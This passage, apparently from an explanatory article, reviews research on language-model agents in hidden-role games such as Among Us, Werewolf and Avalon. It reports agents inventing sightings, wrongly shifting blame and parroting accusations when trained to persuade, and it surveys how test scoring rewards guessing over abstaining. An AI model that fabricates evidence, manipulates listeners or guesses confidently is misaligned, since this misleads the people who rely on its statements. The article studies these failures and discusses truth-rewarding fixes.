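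In one of the games they print, a false report accompanied a correct vote. Yellow had found Purple's body. Green first said "I don't know", but in its second message it said that "Player Red killed Player Blue" and put the body in the wrong room. Blue was alive and spoke next. Red was the impostor, and the group ejected it. Green's invention may not have changed any votes, since Yellow had already raised suspicion of Red in a rather garbled message.

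Another game is presented as an example of agents giving evidence they observed. In it, Pink suspects Red of killing Purple, but the public record refutes this, since the victim was Green and Purple was still alive. Purple was also the impostor.

Impostors learned to shift blame by accusing someone else, and they imitated how crew members talked. In one game, a crew member said that the others were suspicious of Blue, the impostor. Blue's next message began "The other Crewmates are suspicious of Player Pink." Crew members who had not witnessed the killing tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the impostor. When both sides trained against each other over several rounds, the crew still won between 51% and 56% of games.

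Untrained impostors also imitated the crew, though less. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to language models' general ability to continue patterns from the preceding text. Some copying therefore seems to occur without any reward for persuasion.

### Other possible causes of the invented evidence

Sarkar and colleagues describe these behaviours but publish no hallucination or parroting rates, and no comparison of made-up evidence with and without the speaking reward. Their results fit the idea that rewarding persuasion leads agents to invent evidence, but don't test it.

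The training included another signal that could produce the same statements. The world-modelling loss trains the model to predict what it will observe next:

$$L_{\text{world}}=-\lambda\log \pi(o_{t+1}\mid\tau_t,a_t),$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $a_t$ the agent's last action and $\lambda$ the weight of this signal. Its purpose was to preserve the model's language ability, because agents had started to output game actions in the middle of discussions. As a side effect, their messages came to match the patterns of the environment's observations. A model with a great deal of practice at writing that some player is leaving some room may write such a line in a meeting and fill in the wrong player or room. It would then produce a false sighting without having learned that false sightings persuade. Training versions with each signal removed, then checking their messages against the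 game log, would separate these explanations.

The model's small size is another possible cause, which Sarkar and colleagues did not rule out. In a separate test, they trained models of different sizes with the listening loss alone. Accuracy at identifying the impostor rose only from 60% with 169 million parameters to 65% with 7 billion. This suggests that size makes little difference to finding the impostor in this game, but a model can identify the impostor and still misreport what it saw.

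Model size is unlikely to explain the whole problem, since the frontier models that Yuan and colleagues tested in 2026 also made false reports. Size may still matter, because the largest models in the Avalon study had lower hallucination rates than the smallest. But none of these comparisons involved training a large model with a speaking reward, so they can't show whether such a reward would make a large model invent more evidence.

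### Rewarding votes instead of beliefs

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* used rewards for persuasion to train more recent models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. One experiment used One Night Werewolf, a version of Werewolf with one night and one vote. The trained agent played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives the vote. It chose an innocent player as its target and earned reward when the others voted for that player and not for the werewolf. Votes for the target increased with all five models, by 2.1% to 28.7%.

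False accusations are ordinary play for a Minion. The paper's full-game training is more relevant to hallucination because it also covers the honest side, with the trained model controlling all the good players. The reward increased when an agent correctly stated in a private report who belonged to the other side, when other players acted as intended after its message, and when a useful event occurred, such as the ejection of a werewolf. It decreased for badly formatted output and for illegally disclosing hidden information. It had no term for whether a public statement was true.

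The method raised the village side's win rate in nine-player Werewolf from about 10% to at least 95%. The private reports gave the agents a reason to form accurate beliefs before trying to persuade anyone, which seems to matter. In a test that changed only the prompt, telling the small model Qwen3-4B to plan its influence on the others lowered its win rate from 21% to 12%. Telling it to also work out the hidden roles raised the rate to 34%. But rewarding correct beliefs about roles would not stop inventions like Green's, since Green supported a correct accusation with a false report.

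The influence score also counts agreement as success whether the listener has good reasons or is only parroting. In games against nine other models, players voted as the trained agents intended between 58% and 73% of the time, and many of the players who did so were copies of the same trained model.

Rewarding wins alone can also produce empty agreement. In Avalon, the Assassin is an evil player who can still win at the end by identifying Merlin, a good player with secret knowledge. A model trained this way as the Assassin got better at the role while its messages became shorter, often just statements of agreement during missions and votes. Its earlier messages had little effect on the reward, so agreeing hardly reduced it. Agreement may also have helped the model blend in, but the training rewarded neither persuasion nor agreement.

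The paper also reports blinded ratings of complete Werewolf games. One rating measured how well the agents' beliefs fitted the evidence available at the time, and its average rose from 1.35 to 2.25 out of 5 after training. The trained agents still made repetitive accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly. The paper describes the evaluators as human, but it repeats the analysis without games against Qwen3.7-Plus to rule out an overlap between opponent and evaluator. This suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings.

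According to the discussion, rewarding agents for persuasion may increase their influence without making the resulting beliefs more accurate, and rewarding them for agreement may train them to conform. The experiments are consistent with this warning but didn't measure how often the trained agents said false things.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

The frontier models in *QUACK* invented sightings without any training on that game, so a general explanation can't depend on such training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training leads models to make false statements, and that they continue to do so because of how they are usually scored.

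Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that would be right with probability $p$ can expect $p$ points from guessing and zero from answering "I don't know", so it should always guess. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, which favours models that guess.

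*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

A crew member asked for its route can similarly say it isn't sure or name a plausible room. A model that has learned to give specific answers in tests may well do the same in a meeting. The incentive could also encourage parroted accusations, because a player that knows nothing but has to name someone can reasonably guess the player everyone else suspects. There is no direct experimental evidence for either effect in meetings.

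The argument fits meetings less well in other respects. Its account of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, concerns facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A crew member's route, however, is often in the prompt. A closer comparison is DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the letter D in a word it had just received. Kalai and colleagues attribute that error to a poor model for the task, not missing knowledge, and note that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably.

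Their theory also treats a whole response as either valid or wrong, though they acknowledge that longer texts call for degrees of error. A meeting message can contain a dozen claims, some true and some false. The theory does not include suspicious listeners either. Answering "I don't know" merely earns no points on a test, but it could get a player ejected in a meeting. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

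Human approval is a closer parallel to the speaking reward in the game of Sarkar and colleagues, because both depend on how an audience reacts. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, which could help explain why agents go along with earlier speakers. But Kalai and colleagues point out that training on human preferences has also reduced some kinds of hallucination, so its overall effect on meetings could be good or bad.

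### Rewarding truthful discussion

Sarkar and colleagues consider their crew's dishonesty potentially dangerous outside the game and call for future work that optimises for truthfulness. Kalai and colleagues propose a change to scoring that could serve as a starting point. A test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. Correct answers would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and errors would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then pays only if

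$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>t.$$

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. In their 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues tried such rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared ordinary answers with a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under normal scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so it appeared to make performance worse. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty.

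The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model that errors are heavily penalized evidently doesn't stop it from guessing. The study changed only prompts and scoring, so it doesn't show how models would behave after training under these rules.

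Hidden-role games with a map would suit such training, because the engine can check many claims automatically. One possible reward, which none of these studies tested, subtracts a penalty from the speaking reward:

$$r'_t=B_t-B_{t'}-\lambda F_t.$$

Here $F_t$ is the number of claims in the message that contradict the speaker's own trajectory, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. With $\lambda=1$, Green would still earn 0.9 for a true sighting but lose 0.1 for an invented one. The penalty might have to be higher, since a convincing lie to three doubtful crew members could raise their total belief by more than 1.

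A speaker could avoid this reward's penalty by dropping the false sighting and keeping the accusation, because "The impostor is Red" contains nothing that Green's trajectory could contradict. Training might then reduce hallucinated claims but increase parroted ones. Agents might also learn to talk vaguely, as they could under Mirakhor's message check. A fair trial would therefore have to count true sightings, unsupported accusations and false reports, and compare these counts with those of agents trained on the original reward.
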